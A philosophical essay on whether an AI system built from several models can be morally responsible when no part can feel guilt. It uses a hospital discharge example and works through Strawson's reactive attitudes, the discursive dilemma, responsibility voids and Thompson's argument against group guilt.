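# Can an AI system built from many parts be morally responsible if no part can feel guilt?

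## The question, and what Strawson meant by reactive attitudes

A multi-component AI system produces its judgements by combining the outputs of separate models, agents or modules. Suppose a hospital uses one to decide which patients can go home early. One model estimates the chance that a patient will come to serious harm in the first week. Another searches the patient's file for consent, and a third compares the case with the hospital's rules. A short program approves the discharge if the estimate is below 5 per cent, the file contains consent and no rule forbids it. One evening the system discharges a woman of eighty who lives alone. The estimate was 4 per cent, she had signed a general consent form on admission, and no rule applied. She had also told a nurse that she was afraid of being on her own. The nurse wrote this down, but none of the three models used the note. The woman falls that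 night and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her.

Her daughter wants to know who is to blame. It may be the managers who bought the system or the engineers who set the threshold. But the decision came from the system, and perhaps no doctor or engineer in the building would have made it. Could the system itself be blameworthy, meaning that it would be fitting to blame it, whether or not that would do any good? One reason to say no is that no part of it can feel guilt. None of the three models resents or regrets a wrong, and the program that combines their answers is a few lines of logic. A long tradition in moral philosophy, beginning with P. F. Strawson's 1962 British Academy lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, gives this reason some weight.

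### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Strawson wanted to reconcile two camps in the free will debate who disagreed about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do. The "optimists" held that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. The "pessimists" replied that blame is justified only if the wrongdoer deserves it, and that nobody could deserve it if determinism were true. Strawson thought the optimists had left out something vital, and that the pessimists had looked for it in metaphysics when it lay in how people ordinarily react to one another.

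Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. My resentment responds to the quality of his will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that his action expresses. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses to the good or ill will that people show. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, Hieronymi (2020) describes a reactive attitude as x's reaction to what x perceives or believes about the quality of y's will towards z. In resentment, x and z are the same person, since the victim reacts to how somebody treated her. In indignation, all three are different people. In guilt, x and y are the same person, since the wrongdoer reacts to her own will towards someone else.

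Frustration and disappointment are not reactive attitudes, since a person can feel them without any view of anyone's will, as when people get frustrated with lifts. The daughter's frustration with the discharge system therefore needs no explanation. But if she resents the system, she is treating it as something that showed her mother too little regard, and she is either right or mistaken to do so.

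Strawson distinguished two ways resentment can be out of place, which later writers call excuse and exemption. An excuse, such as "he didn't know", "he was pushed" or "they left him no alternative", shows that the act expressed no ill will. Others can still resent the agent for other things. An exemption shows that the agent is not a fit target of blame at all, or not at the time. Strawson's examples include young children, people with severe mental illness and people whose behaviour is compulsive.

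Suppose a clerk had put another patient's test results in the woman's file, and the harm model had used them. That would be grounds for an excuse, if a system can have excuses. Someone who says that a set of models is the wrong sort of thing to resent is claiming an exemption, which is much broader. It would cover every decision the system makes, including those based on full and correct information. It would also rule out gratitude from the patients who went home early and did well.

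People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards an exempt person. They see him as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps just avoid. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. Strawson says one can fight or negotiate with such a person, but not quarrel or reason with him. A hospital that retrains the harm model or lowers the threshold is taking this attitude towards its system.

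That proves little about the system, though. Strawson points out that people can take the same attitude to normal adults, for reasons of policy, out of curiosity, or to escape what he calls the strains of involvement. Exemption can also be partial. In Strawson's example, parents treat a small child partly as someone to train and partly as someone who can already be thanked or reproached, and the mixture changes as the child grows.

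Strawson argued that people suspend resentment because they find the agent incapable, in some or all respects, of ordinary relations with other people, and never because they believe the behaviour was determined. On his account, then, the discharge system is not exempt merely because it is a program whose output follows from its inputs. Anyone who wants to exempt it on his terms has to name an incapacity, and the obvious candidate is that it cannot feel guilt.

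### Why it should matter whether the target can feel guilt

Strawson's remarks about guilt are brief and easy to overstate. He lists guilt among the "self-reactive" attitudes, along with the sense of obligation, compunction, remorse and shame, and then imagines an agent "wholly impervious" to them. He says that people who see an agent this way tend to lose their resentment, and to that extent do not see him as morally responsible. The passage is about someone who lacks all of these attitudes, so it leaves open what to think of an agent who feels bound by obligations but never feels guilty. Strawson also did not think the attitudes had to be strong feelings. He put indignation and remorse on a continuum with quieter dispositions, such as an offender's readiness to accept a punishment as just.

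The reasoning is also missing a reason why responsibility should depend on what the agent being blamed can feel. On Strawson's account, a responsible agent is one whom others can fittingly resent, and resentment is a feeling in the person who blames.

His followers answer with the idea of a demand. Strawson held that reactive attitudes rest on a demand that people show each other some goodwill, and he wrote at one point that the "making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." R. Jay Wallace built a theory of responsibility on that claim in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*. On his theory, holding someone, including oneself, to a moral demand means being prone to resentment, indignation or guilt when that person violates it. Gary Watson proposed in the 1980s that the reactive attitudes are forms of communication, and he later used the idea to work out what an agent must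 be capable of to be responsible. Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint*, also treats blame as a demand that one person addresses to another. The person blamed acknowledges the demand's authority by feeling guilt. *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, Menges's reply to Wallace's defence of public blame, discusses an account on which blaming oneself is simply experiencing guilt.

If blame is a demand, its target should be able to respond to it, and people seem to do so by feeling guilt. Thompson (2018), in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*, describes the successful case. Other people's blame makes the wrongdoer aware of what he did. He feels guilt and communicates it, in words or by making amends. When the people blaming him see that he understands and acknowledges the wrong, their blame subsides and normal relations can resume. If the target cannot feel guilt, this sequence fails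 at the second step.

An agent that understood the blamers' demand, accepted that it had done wrong, paid compensation and changed its conduct would seem to have done much of what they asked, even without feeling guilt. Thompson denies that this is enough, arguing that people want a wrongdoer to care and not just go through the motions. The link between guilt and blameworthiness may also be looser than it seems. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, mentions Bernard Williams's argument that some first-person reactive attitudes are rational even in people who are not responsible (the usual example is a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own). If Williams is right, guilt and resentment may be fitting under different conditions, and it is less clear why an agent would have to be capable of guilt to be a fitting target of resentment.

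Watson himself raises a further difficulty. If only members of the moral community, who can understand its demands, can be responsible, then extreme evil seems to exempt the evildoer. Robert H. Wallace (not R. Jay Wallace) counts this as one of two damning problems for Strawson's theory. Much the same problem arises for machines, because a system that disregarded everyone and could not respond to reproach would be less open to blame than one that was only sometimes careless.

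### Two readings of Strawson, and a rival

Whether moral responsibility requires the capacity to feel guilt depends on how the reactive attitudes relate to responsibility, and Strawson's readers disagree about that.

On one reading, the reactive attitudes constitute responsibility. To be responsible is to be a fitting object of these attitudes, and nothing deeper makes them fitting. Philosophers call this response-dependence. Similarly, a joke is funny because people with a decent sense of humour find it funny. Strawson's lecture gives this reading good support. He says that the framework of reactive attitudes as a whole neither needs nor permits a justification from outside, and he compares it to the habit of forming beliefs by induction, which people can refine but could not give up.

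On the other reading, the attitudes respond to something that exists independently of them. The man who treads on a hand out of contempt has already shown ill will, and he is blameworthy for it before anybody resents him. Piovarchy (2023) says in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* that most philosophers think of blame this way, although they most often attribute response-dependence to Strawson. Piovarchy finds response-dependence unsatisfying as an explanation. We explain little about what makes a man blameworthy by saying that people tend to blame men like him.

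Smith and Vickers (2021), who apply Strawson to AI in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, also reject a purely response-dependent view, on which people's reactions alone determine who is responsible. They note that a person may resent someone whose severe disability does not show, and then discover that the resentment was misplaced all along. It was misplaced because of the facts about the disabled person, whatever the observer felt. A defender can reply that only informed attitudes count, and that the discovery supplied the missing information. But the defender must then say which attitudes are properly formed, which is hard. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, a paper about blame and robots, relay the criticism that reactive attitudes often track differences of power and keep vulnerable groups in line. Sorting the good reactions from the bad seems to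 require some standard besides the reactions.

McGeer (2014) takes Strawson's position to be openly consequentialist as well, which would make the effects of blaming people part of the justification for blaming them. The question about the discharge system does not depend on this, because retraining the harm model might do a lot of good even if the system is not blameworthy for anything.

The two main readings differ in what the absence of guilt could show, though on either one the claim that responsibility requires guilt needs further argument. If the reactive attitudes respond to ill will, guilt comes after the wrong, and, as Piovarchy argues, a target's inability to feel it might make blame pointless without making it undeserved. To show that blame is undeserved, one would have to show that an agent without moral emotions cannot display ill will in the first place. The argument from guilt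 has a better chance if the attitudes constitute responsibility, but it then depends on whom people with well-formed sensibilities actually blame, and Piovarchy observes that a great many people blame companies and governments much as they blame individuals.

Piovarchy's own position, attributionism, does not include the requirement. It holds that agents are blameworthy for the objectionable evaluative judgements their acts express, even if they could not have judged otherwise. An evaluative judgement is an agent's view of what counts as a reason, for instance that the pain an act will cause someone is no reason against it.

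Piovarchy illustrates this with two invented companies. ACME Co. knowingly poisons a water supply, and its decision structure prevents it from putting anything before profit. Wonka Co. poisons a river because it does not understand what its effluent does and has no reason to check. Piovarchy holds that ACME is blameworthy, even though it could not have decided differently, and that Wonka is not.

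The discharge system is a bit like each of them. It resembles Wonka in that it never took account of the woman's fear. But it had an estimate of the danger to her, 4 per cent, and it went ahead. Before blaming the system, an attributionist has to decide whether it judged a risk of this size to an old woman acceptable, or whether the number only fell on the right side of a threshold that an engineer chose. For the attributionist, it doesn't matter whether the system can feel guilt.

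### The argument in five steps

The case against holding such a system responsible can now be put in a form that shows where it might fail.

1. Only an agent capable of guilt can be morally responsible.
2. A procedure forms the system's attitudes out of those of its parts.
3. The parts have no reactive attitudes.
4. The procedure cannot produce what the parts lack.
5. So the system is not morally responsible.

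The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Steps 2 to 4 imply that the system is incapable of guilt, and the conclusion follows from that and step 1.

It is modelled on Thompson's argument about group agents, which are organised collectives whose beliefs, goals and actions are distinct from those of their members. He is arguing against Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose conditions for responsibility (a morally significant choice, the ability to judge it, and control over it) do not include emotion. Thompson replies that a group can derive beliefs from its members' beliefs by inference, but cannot derive guilt in the same way. He also describes an arrangement very close to the hospital's, the distributed premise-based procedure, in which different members or departments each decide one premise and the conclusion follows logically. An important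 difference is that committee members are people, who can feel guilt, so step 3 is false of them. Thompson therefore needs a stronger claim than step 4, namely that a group cannot derive guilt even from members who can feel it. Step 3 does look true of the hospital's three models.

Step 1 is about the capacity to feel guilt. Many wrongdoers feel no guilt about what they did, and others usually blame them more for it. The hard cases for this step are people who judge right and wrong but seem unable to feel guilt about anything. Experiments on how people blame a person, a company and a machine for the same act are also relevant, at least for those who think that reactive attitudes constitute responsibility.

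A safety committee that votes on premises can end up accepting a conclusion that every member rejects. This case tests step 2 because it shows in what sense an attitude can belong to the group as a whole. Panels of language models that judge moral questions test whether existing AI systems can have attitudes in the same sense. A panel's verdict might belong to the panel as a single agent, or it might be only a tally of the models' judgments.

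One objection to step 3 comes from proposals to build machines with a component that computes guilt. If such a component has a reactive attitude, step 3 is false of any system that includes one, but the objection fails if the component only calculates a quantity that engineers have labelled "guilt".

Step 4 needs the most philosophical argument. It is false as a general principle about wholes and parts, since a glass of water is liquid but no single molecule in it is. Defending it therefore requires a reason that applies to guilt in particular. We can use the same committee, once it has to judge its own fault, to test whether a procedure can produce guilt as it produces a verdict. A company's apology lets us test whether some state of an organisation could play the role of guilt without being a feeling.

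Even if the argument succeeds, the woman was still hurt, and responsibility for her fall might pass in full to the people who built, bought and ran the system. Or there might be a responsibility gap, meaning that less responsibility can be assigned for the harm than if one human being had done the same thing. To see which of these happens in practice, we can look at two real harms with many contributors, a ferry disaster and an attack by AI agents.

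## A safety committee that accepts what every member rejects

Three employees of a worker-owned company have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy the guard if three things are true, and otherwise not: the danger is serious, the guard works, and they can all bear the loss of pay. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees who divide like this (the last row adds up the votes):

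| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Buy the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | no, 3–0 |

Each member reasons consistently, rejecting a different premise and therefore the purchase. But if the committee took a majority vote on all four questions, it would contradict its starting rule by holding that the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable, but that it should not buy the guard.

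List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed a milder version in courts. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract, while only one judge believes both. In that case, the defendant loses if the judges vote on each issue separately but wins if they vote directly on liability.

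The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the purchase, which it then rejects. Or it can use the premise-based procedure, voting on each premise and deriving the conclusion by logic, but then it buys a guard that all three members think it should not buy. It could also keep the unanimous rejection and drop one of the premises, but every premise passed 2–1, so the committee can't tell from the votes which one to drop.

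### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting rule would not help, at least if it has to meet some conditions that look quite modest. List and Pettit consider a group of two or more people who judge a set of connected propositions. The set contains at least two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". A voting rule takes everyone's judgements as input and returns the group's judgements. They ask that the rule satisfy three conditions:

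- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' judgements, provided each member's own judgements are rational.
- **Anonymity.** If the members swap their sets of judgements among themselves, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

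They also define a set of judgements as rational if it is complete (for each proposition, it includes the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never includes both) and deductively closed (it includes every proposition under discussion that follows from the others in it). The theorem is that no rule satisfying universal domain, anonymity and systematicity always gives the group a rational set of judgements.

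The proof uses a group of three people. The first accepts both P and Q, the second accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P and Q each have two supporters, and so does the negation of "P and Q", which the second and third members accept. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions with the same number of supporters get the same verdict, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because "P and Q" follows from P and Q. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", so it must also accept P, which it did not.

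For larger odd-sized groups, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so the argument still works. In an even-sized group, the same construction produces a tie between "P and Q" and its negation, and the group has to accept both or neither.

Majority voting, two-thirds voting and unanimity rules all satisfy the three conditions, so each will sometimes leave the group with an irrational set of judgements. The premise-based procedure avoids this by violating systematicity. A premise passes if at least two of the three members accept it, but the members' views on the conclusion do not count. In the table, the committee approves the purchase although no member accepts it, whereas a premise that no member accepted would fail. The procedure meets the other two conditions because it works for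 any combination of votes and ignores who cast them.

Giving up systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is the most controversial of the three conditions, means that somebody has to decide which propositions are the premises. The premises must be logically independent, or the dilemma can reappear among them. List and Pettit concede that nothing else marks a proposition as a premise, and one person's premise may be another's conclusion. So whether the committee "believes" that it should buy the guard depends partly on how someone drew up the agenda.

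The committee has other ways out, but they don't suit it very well. The members could bring their views closer together. List proved in 2001 that majority voting gives consistent results for an odd-numbered group if its members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. A, B and C cannot form such a line, because each is alone in rejecting one premise and so would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. The members could instead let a chairperson settle such conflicts, which violates anonymity. Or they could give up completeness and accept only what has very broad support. With four propositions to vote on, any threshold above three quarters guarantees consistency, and in a group of three that means unanimity. The committee would then decide against the guard and have no view on any of the three premises.

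### When nobody considers the conclusion

Large organisations rarely ask every member to judge every question. Under the distributed premise-based procedure, an electrician might judge the danger, an engineer the guard, and someone in payroll the loss of pay. None of them has to consider whether the company should buy the guard, or even know that anyone is thinking of buying one. Thompson, in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*, finds it plausible that large corporations make decisions this way.

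This procedure violates anonymity as well as systematicity, because it matters who judges what. Suppose A, B and C keep the opinions in the table and each decides one premise. There are six ways to assign the premises. The company buys the guard if A judges the danger, C the guard and B the loss, or if B judges the danger, A the guard and C the loss. Under the other four arrangements, somebody gets the premise they reject, and the company keeps the money for the pay rise. So whoever assigns the premises can settle the outcome without having a view on any of them.

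### Whose judgement is it?

The committee can give a good argument for buying the guard, which is that the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. But no member believes all of these claims, and all three members reject the conclusion. In the distributed version, the members may have no opinion on the conclusion. If the judgement that the company should buy the guard belongs to anyone, it seems to belong to the committee. This is the main reason philosophers take such cases to show that a group can have judgements of its own. The group's judgements still depend on what its members think about the premises, but nobody can work out the group's view on a question from the members' views on that question.

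This argument needs more support, because it is easy to get a result that no member holds. If three people guess the weight of a pig at 60, 70 and 95 kilos, the average is 75, which nobody guessed, but we don't conclude that a fourth party believes the pig weighs 75 kilos.

Unlike the average, the committee has to take account of its earlier judgements when it makes new ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. When it decides in September whether to cut other spending, it has to stand by those promises or revise them. Similarly, if the safety committee found the danger serious in March and has to decide in June whether to train staff to treat electric shocks, it can change its mind, but it cannot treat the danger as slight without revising its March judgement.

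A group that keeps its judgements consistent over months, offers them as reasons and acts on them does much of what a person with beliefs does. A committee that voted once and dissolved would be closer to the pig example. So the second step of the argument against blaming multi-component systems, that a procedure forms the system's attitudes out of those of its parts, is plausible for some committees and not for others, even if they count votes in the same way.

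### Whether the members answer for the purchase

Suppose the committee buys the guard and this turns out to be a mistake, because the danger was slight and, without the pay rise, one of their colleagues falls behind on her rent. A, B and C can each truthfully say they opposed it. Pettit concluded from cases like this that no member is responsible for the decision. Philosophers call such an outcome a responsibility void, and Pettit took it as a reason to hold the group itself responsible.

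Hindriks (2009), in *Corporate Responsibility and Judgment Aggregation*, finds this argument inconclusive because it takes too little account of how well the members assessed the reasons for and against. If A and B were careless in judging the danger serious, they are at fault for that, whatever they thought about the purchase. Szigeti, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, also denies that the group has anything left to answer for once we have analysed what the individuals did. If A and B were careful but wrong, an individualist can say that their colleague suffered a misfortune and that nobody, including the committee, is to blame.

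I think this works for the case as described, but it leaves out errors that come from the procedure itself. Suppose each premise the committee accepts has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the three are independent. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. The members can judge every premise sensibly and the committee will still buy things it shouldn't about two times in three. The individualist will blame whoever adopted the procedure, often rightly. That answer is less convincing if the founders are long gone and the committee has kept the procedure out of habit.

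Another reply is that the members had more control than they admit. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) study outcomes that result from several people's actions and for which none of them is responsible. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is an autonomous agent, her conduct contributed causally to the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. Her conduct contributed if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that together sufficed for the outcome.

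A, B and C all seem to meet these conditions. Every premise passed 2–1, so any member could have stopped the purchase by changing a single yes to no. Each could also have voted no on all three premises, which could not have helped the purchase through. Braham and van Hees argued in 2011 that there is no void in the discursive dilemma if members may vote against their own opinions. *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) similarly argues that members control the group's attitudes if they can vote strategically, and are therefore responsible for what the group does.

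But A would have had to lie, because A thinks that the danger is serious and that the guard works, and the committee asked about those two things. If everyone who opposed the purchase voted no on every premise, the premise-based procedure would give the same result as a vote on the purchase, and there would be little point in having it. So, according to the argument, the members are responsible for the purchase because they answered honestly. Whether that is fair depends on whether lying was a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees set this question aside in their 2018 paper by assuming that all available alternatives are reasonable.

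Any of the three could have tried to stop it more honestly, by objecting to the procedure beforehand or asking the others to reconsider once it had clearly produced a decision nobody wanted. Their failure to do so seems to me a better reason to hold them responsible than their votes. That reason doesn't apply to the distributed version, where the electrician may never learn what the company did with her answer.

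### What the formal results establish

In their 2018 paper, Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of decision procedures, any procedure that has no dictator and rules out voids must allow responsibility to fragment. They define a dictator as someone who can force any possible outcome, whatever the others do. Responsibility is fragmented when at least some of the responsible people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

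In their example, an economics department has to choose between three candidates: Ben and Alice, both social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, and the chairman breaks it in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for hiring a man, but not for hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for both. Similarly, A helped the safety committee to accept that the danger is serious and that the guard works, but voted against the claim that the loss is bearable.

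Voids also occur where nobody would think of blaming a group. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central, and neither could have done anything to make a meeting more likely. On Braham and van Hees's account, neither friend is responsible for their failure to meet, but it would be odd to conclude that the pair must be. So even if the safety committee's decision did leave a void, we would need a further reason to think that the committee itself is responsible.

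Duijf and Van De Putte later gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a void in settings like the discursive dilemma, as Jiang and Naumov (2025) report in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. Jiang and Naumov themselves use a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome only if she had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did.

If A, B and C vote at the same time, none of them is responsible under this test, because the other two might have voted yes on everything. The result changes if they vote in turn and each knows the earlier votes. A votes first and cannot guarantee that the purchase is blocked. But A votes that the loss is unbearable, so B could have blocked the purchase by agreeing. B doesn't agree, and C could then have blocked it by voting no on either the guard or the loss. B and C are therefore responsible, and A avoids responsibility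 only by having voted first.

Even when members vote in turn, a responsibility gap can remain. Suppose A and B both vote yes on everything. C can no longer prevent the purchase, and neither A nor B could have guaranteed that it would be prevented, so nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov deal with such cases by asking who is responsible for the gap. An agent is second-order responsible if she could have guaranteed that either the outcome would not occur or someone would be responsible for it. If nobody could have done that, we can look for third-order responsibility, and so on. Here A and B are both second-order responsible, because a single no from either would have given C the power to stop the purchase.

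They prove that this always ends. The theorem covers *n* agents who act in a fixed sequence, each acting once and knowing all the earlier choices. If the outcome should not have happened, at least one agent is responsible for it at some order no higher than *n*, so a committee of three never needs more than three orders.

This result matters less for blame than it may seem, because there can be a "gap" in this technical sense even when two people are plainly to blame. A and B wanted the guard, voted for it and got it, yet neither is responsible under the basic definition. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, discuss a more serious example. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible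 on this definition, because neither alone could have saved him. Jiang and Naumov accept that one can argue the opposite, since each refusal was enough to guarantee the execution. I suspect most people would.

The second paper also shows that gaps are hard to detect. When a procedure is written as a logical formula, deciding whether it can ever leave a gap is Π₃-complete, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method for doing it. Deciding whether the procedure can ever make several agents responsible at once, as B and C are above, is Π₂-complete, which is one level easier but still hard. We can check a procedure for three employees by hand, but the designers of a system with hundreds of components generally could not check theirs that way.

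### List and Pettit's conditions for a responsible group

Even if A, B and C all share responsibility for the purchase, the committee might be responsible too. List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* gives three conditions for responsibility, which are the same for groups as for people. The agent must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge the options in those terms, and it must have the control needed to choose between them.

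The safety committee does fairly well on these conditions. A decision that could leave someone electrocuted or short of rent is clearly significant, and the committee decides whether the company buys the guard. The condition about judgement is harder to meet. The committee voted on the danger, the guard and the money, but never on whether it would be wrong to make the worst-paid worker give up her rise. Any member could have proposed this as a fourth premise, though, and the committee would have judged it in the same way as the others. The hospital's discharge system can't add a question, because its engineers fixed the questions in advance, and "is she afraid to be alone?" was not one of them. It may therefore fail the condition about judgement, for a reason unrelated to guilt.

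Thompson points out in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents* that List and Pettit refer to Strawson only once, when they explain blame. To blame someone, they write, is to take the stance of a creditor to whom that person owes at least an apology. This typically involves resentment, and those who take the same stance towards themselves feel guilt. Their account therefore treats guilt as part of blaming oneself, but not as a condition for being responsible.

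## Whether a committee can derive guilt as it derives a verdict

Suppose the safety committee had voted only on the purchase, turned the guard down 3–0 and kept the pay rise. A few months later, a machinist named Tom loses the use of his right hand after an electric shock, and the committee meets to judge its own conduct. The members agree that the committee is to blame if three things are true: the unguarded machine gave Tom the shock, a guard would have stopped a shock from that machine, and the committee had no excuse for not buying the guard. They vote only on these premises and deduce the conclusion from the results.

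A thinks the committee had an excuse because its members could not bear the loss of pay. B thinks the guard would not have worked. C thinks the shock came from a faulty lamp. Each member therefore rejects one premise of the case for blame and accepts the other two, so all three pass 2–1. The committee concludes that it is to blame for Tom's injury, although no member believes this.

The vote on excuses would be harder if the excuse were ignorance. Brown, in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, assumes that groups can be morally responsible and argues that ignorance can then plausibly excuse them, as it can excuse a person. A government might say that it did not know how infectious a new coronavirus variant was. But if one electrician knew about the bad wiring and never told the committee, it is not obvious whether the committee knew.

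The committee now holds that it is guilty, whatever its members think. Holding this is different from being guilty. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert uses "collective moral guilt" for the moral condition itself, which is what others will blame a group for if it is blameworthy. The committee could be in that condition without ever voting on it, and if C is right about the lamp, the vote was wrong. Holding that one is guilty is also different from feeling guilty, as when a driver agrees with a shrug that the accident was his fault. Nobody feels guilty on the committee's behalf, since each member thinks the committee is not to blame. So if the committee has a feeling of guilt as well as a belief that it is guilty, the procedure must have produced that feeling.

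### Thompson's argument

Other philosophers had already denied that groups can have emotions. Some said that groups are made of the wrong stuff, since an organisation chart is not the sort of thing that feels. Others said that groups are not unified enough to be conscious. Thompson offers a different reason in *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*, and someone who credits committees with beliefs could accept it. His argument goes roughly like this:

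1. Beliefs and preferences have propositions as their intentional objects (the intentional object of a mental state is what it is about or directed at).
2. Rules of inference lead from propositions to propositions, which is how a group can come to have beliefs and preferences that its members lack.
3. Guilt and the other moral emotions have agents as their intentional objects.
4. Agents are not propositions, so rules of inference do not apply to them.
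5. A group therefore cannot acquire guilt in the way it acquires beliefs and preferences.
6. Since moral emotions are central to moral responsibility, there is reason not to treat a group without them as a moral agent.

The argument applies equally well to preferences and beliefs. In Thompson's example, the committee has to decide whether it wants a guard that is compact, unobtrusive, easy to clean, or all three. The members' votes can conflict just as they did over the purchase, and the same procedure resolves the conflict. But the object of Tom's resentment is the committee itself, and a committee cannot be the conclusion of an argument.

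It is less clear which agent guilt is directed at. Thompson speaks of guilt towards other people, while Piovarchy summarizes the argument as requiring guilt to be directed at oneself. Ordinary guilt seems to involve both, and the argument works either way, because neither Tom nor the committee is a proposition.

If A, B and C all felt guilty, that would not help much to show that the committee itself is responsible. Thompson points out that if we can attribute a group's attitudes to its members, we can attribute its responsibility to them too, which leaves nothing for the group itself to answer for.

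Thompson also holds that believing one has done wrong can justify guilt, but the belief need not come first. Someone who has learnt that his pangs of guilt are usually accurate may feel one and infer that he has wronged somebody. Thompson requires only some causal relation between the guilt and the belief. The committee has the belief that would justify guilt, but on his view it cannot come to feel guilt.

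### Neurons, inference and persons

People feel guilt even though their neurons don't. Arguing that a whole must lack something because its parts lack it is the fallacy of composition, and the fourth step of the argument about the discharge system commits this fallacy if we read the step as a general principle.

Thompson does not need that principle, because he argues from what the procedure does to its inputs. Similarly, we can know without checking every sum that adding whole numbers never gives a fraction.

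Thompson concludes that a group cannot generate guilt in the way it generates beliefs, and then that it has no guilt at all. The second conclusion follows only if inference is the only way a group can acquire attitudes. But neurons have no beliefs from which a brain could infer guilt, and the brain still produces it. So guilt can arise in a whole by some means other than inference.

That may be true of a committee that does nothing as a group except vote and apply logic, and of the discharge system, in which a few lines of code combine three answers. It is less plausible for a system whose parts were trained together and exchange long lists of numbers instead of verdicts, because the rules of inference do not limit what such a system can produce. But this is not evidence that the system feels guilt. Nobody knows in much detail how brains produce guilt, so nobody can say whether the system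 does anything similar.

Some philosophers would also question the comparison between members and neurons. Berrutti Bartesaghi (2026), in *Constituted Group Agents*, argues that members constitute a group without being parts of it. One of her objections to treating members as parts is that a part of a part is normally a part of the whole, so if C were part of the committee, C's left knee would be too. If she is right, applying facts about brains and neurons to committees requires further argument.

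A more basic problem for Thompson is that people do not infer guilt either. A woman who has hurt a friend may infer that she has done wrong. If she then feels guilty, her belief causes the guilt, but she does not infer it. She can therefore feel guilty even though no rule of inference leads to guilt in her case or the committee's.

The committee can derive the conclusion that it should buy a guard, but it cannot derive the guard itself, because a guard is not a proposition. It gets the guard because its decision causes somebody to place an order. The verdict "we are to blame" might likewise cause a change in the committee that deserves to be called guilt.

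Suppose a standing rule required the committee, after any such verdict, to put the injured person's needs first on every agenda, reopen its earlier decisions about safety, and give injuries more weight than before. A proposition would trigger the rule, but the rule would change how the committee deliberates. Thompson says that List and Pettit think group emotions are best analysed by their function, and that they call it at best an open question whether groups have pleasures and pains.

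Thompson could reply that this change isn't guilt because nobody feels it. That reply is the older objection about consciousness, and the point about propositions no longer adds anything to it. That objection may be correct, but as Piovarchy notes, it begs the question against philosophers who define mental states by what they do.

The claim that guilt has an agent as its object, while belief has a proposition, is also less secure than it looks. The committee's belief that it is to blame for Tom's injury is about Tom and the committee, in the ordinary sense of "about". Emotions can also be directed at something much like a proposition, as when Tom resents the fact that others kept the money.

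A defender of Thompson can say that believing things about Tom is not the same as resenting or loving him. Someone could believe every truth about how he had failed Tom and feel nothing. That seems right. But he is already thinking about Tom, so his attitude has a person as its object. He lacks concern for Tom, and a lack of concern is a better reason than the logic of propositions to doubt that the committee has guilt.

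### What blame is for

Thompson thinks concern matters because the purpose of blame is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding into line with the victim's. On his account, resentment is the victim's view of a wrong and guilt is the wrongdoer's view of the same wrong. Tom thinks the committee put a pay rise before his safety, and he wants the committee to see this as he does.

The verdict gives Tom part of what he wants. The committee now accepts that the machine hurt him, that a guard would have prevented it and that there was no excuse, and it may apologise and compensate him. But Tom also wants the committee to care, and Thompson holds that caring requires feeling.

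Two reviewers of Piovarchy's paper suggested less demanding accounts of caring. A company might care about its employees by valuing them and acting accordingly, for example by buying safety equipment at some cost to its long-term profits. Or caring about something might mean regularly considering it when deliberating. A committee that followed the standing rule would care about Tom in both senses. He might still suspect that the rule was for show, but people can also fake concern.

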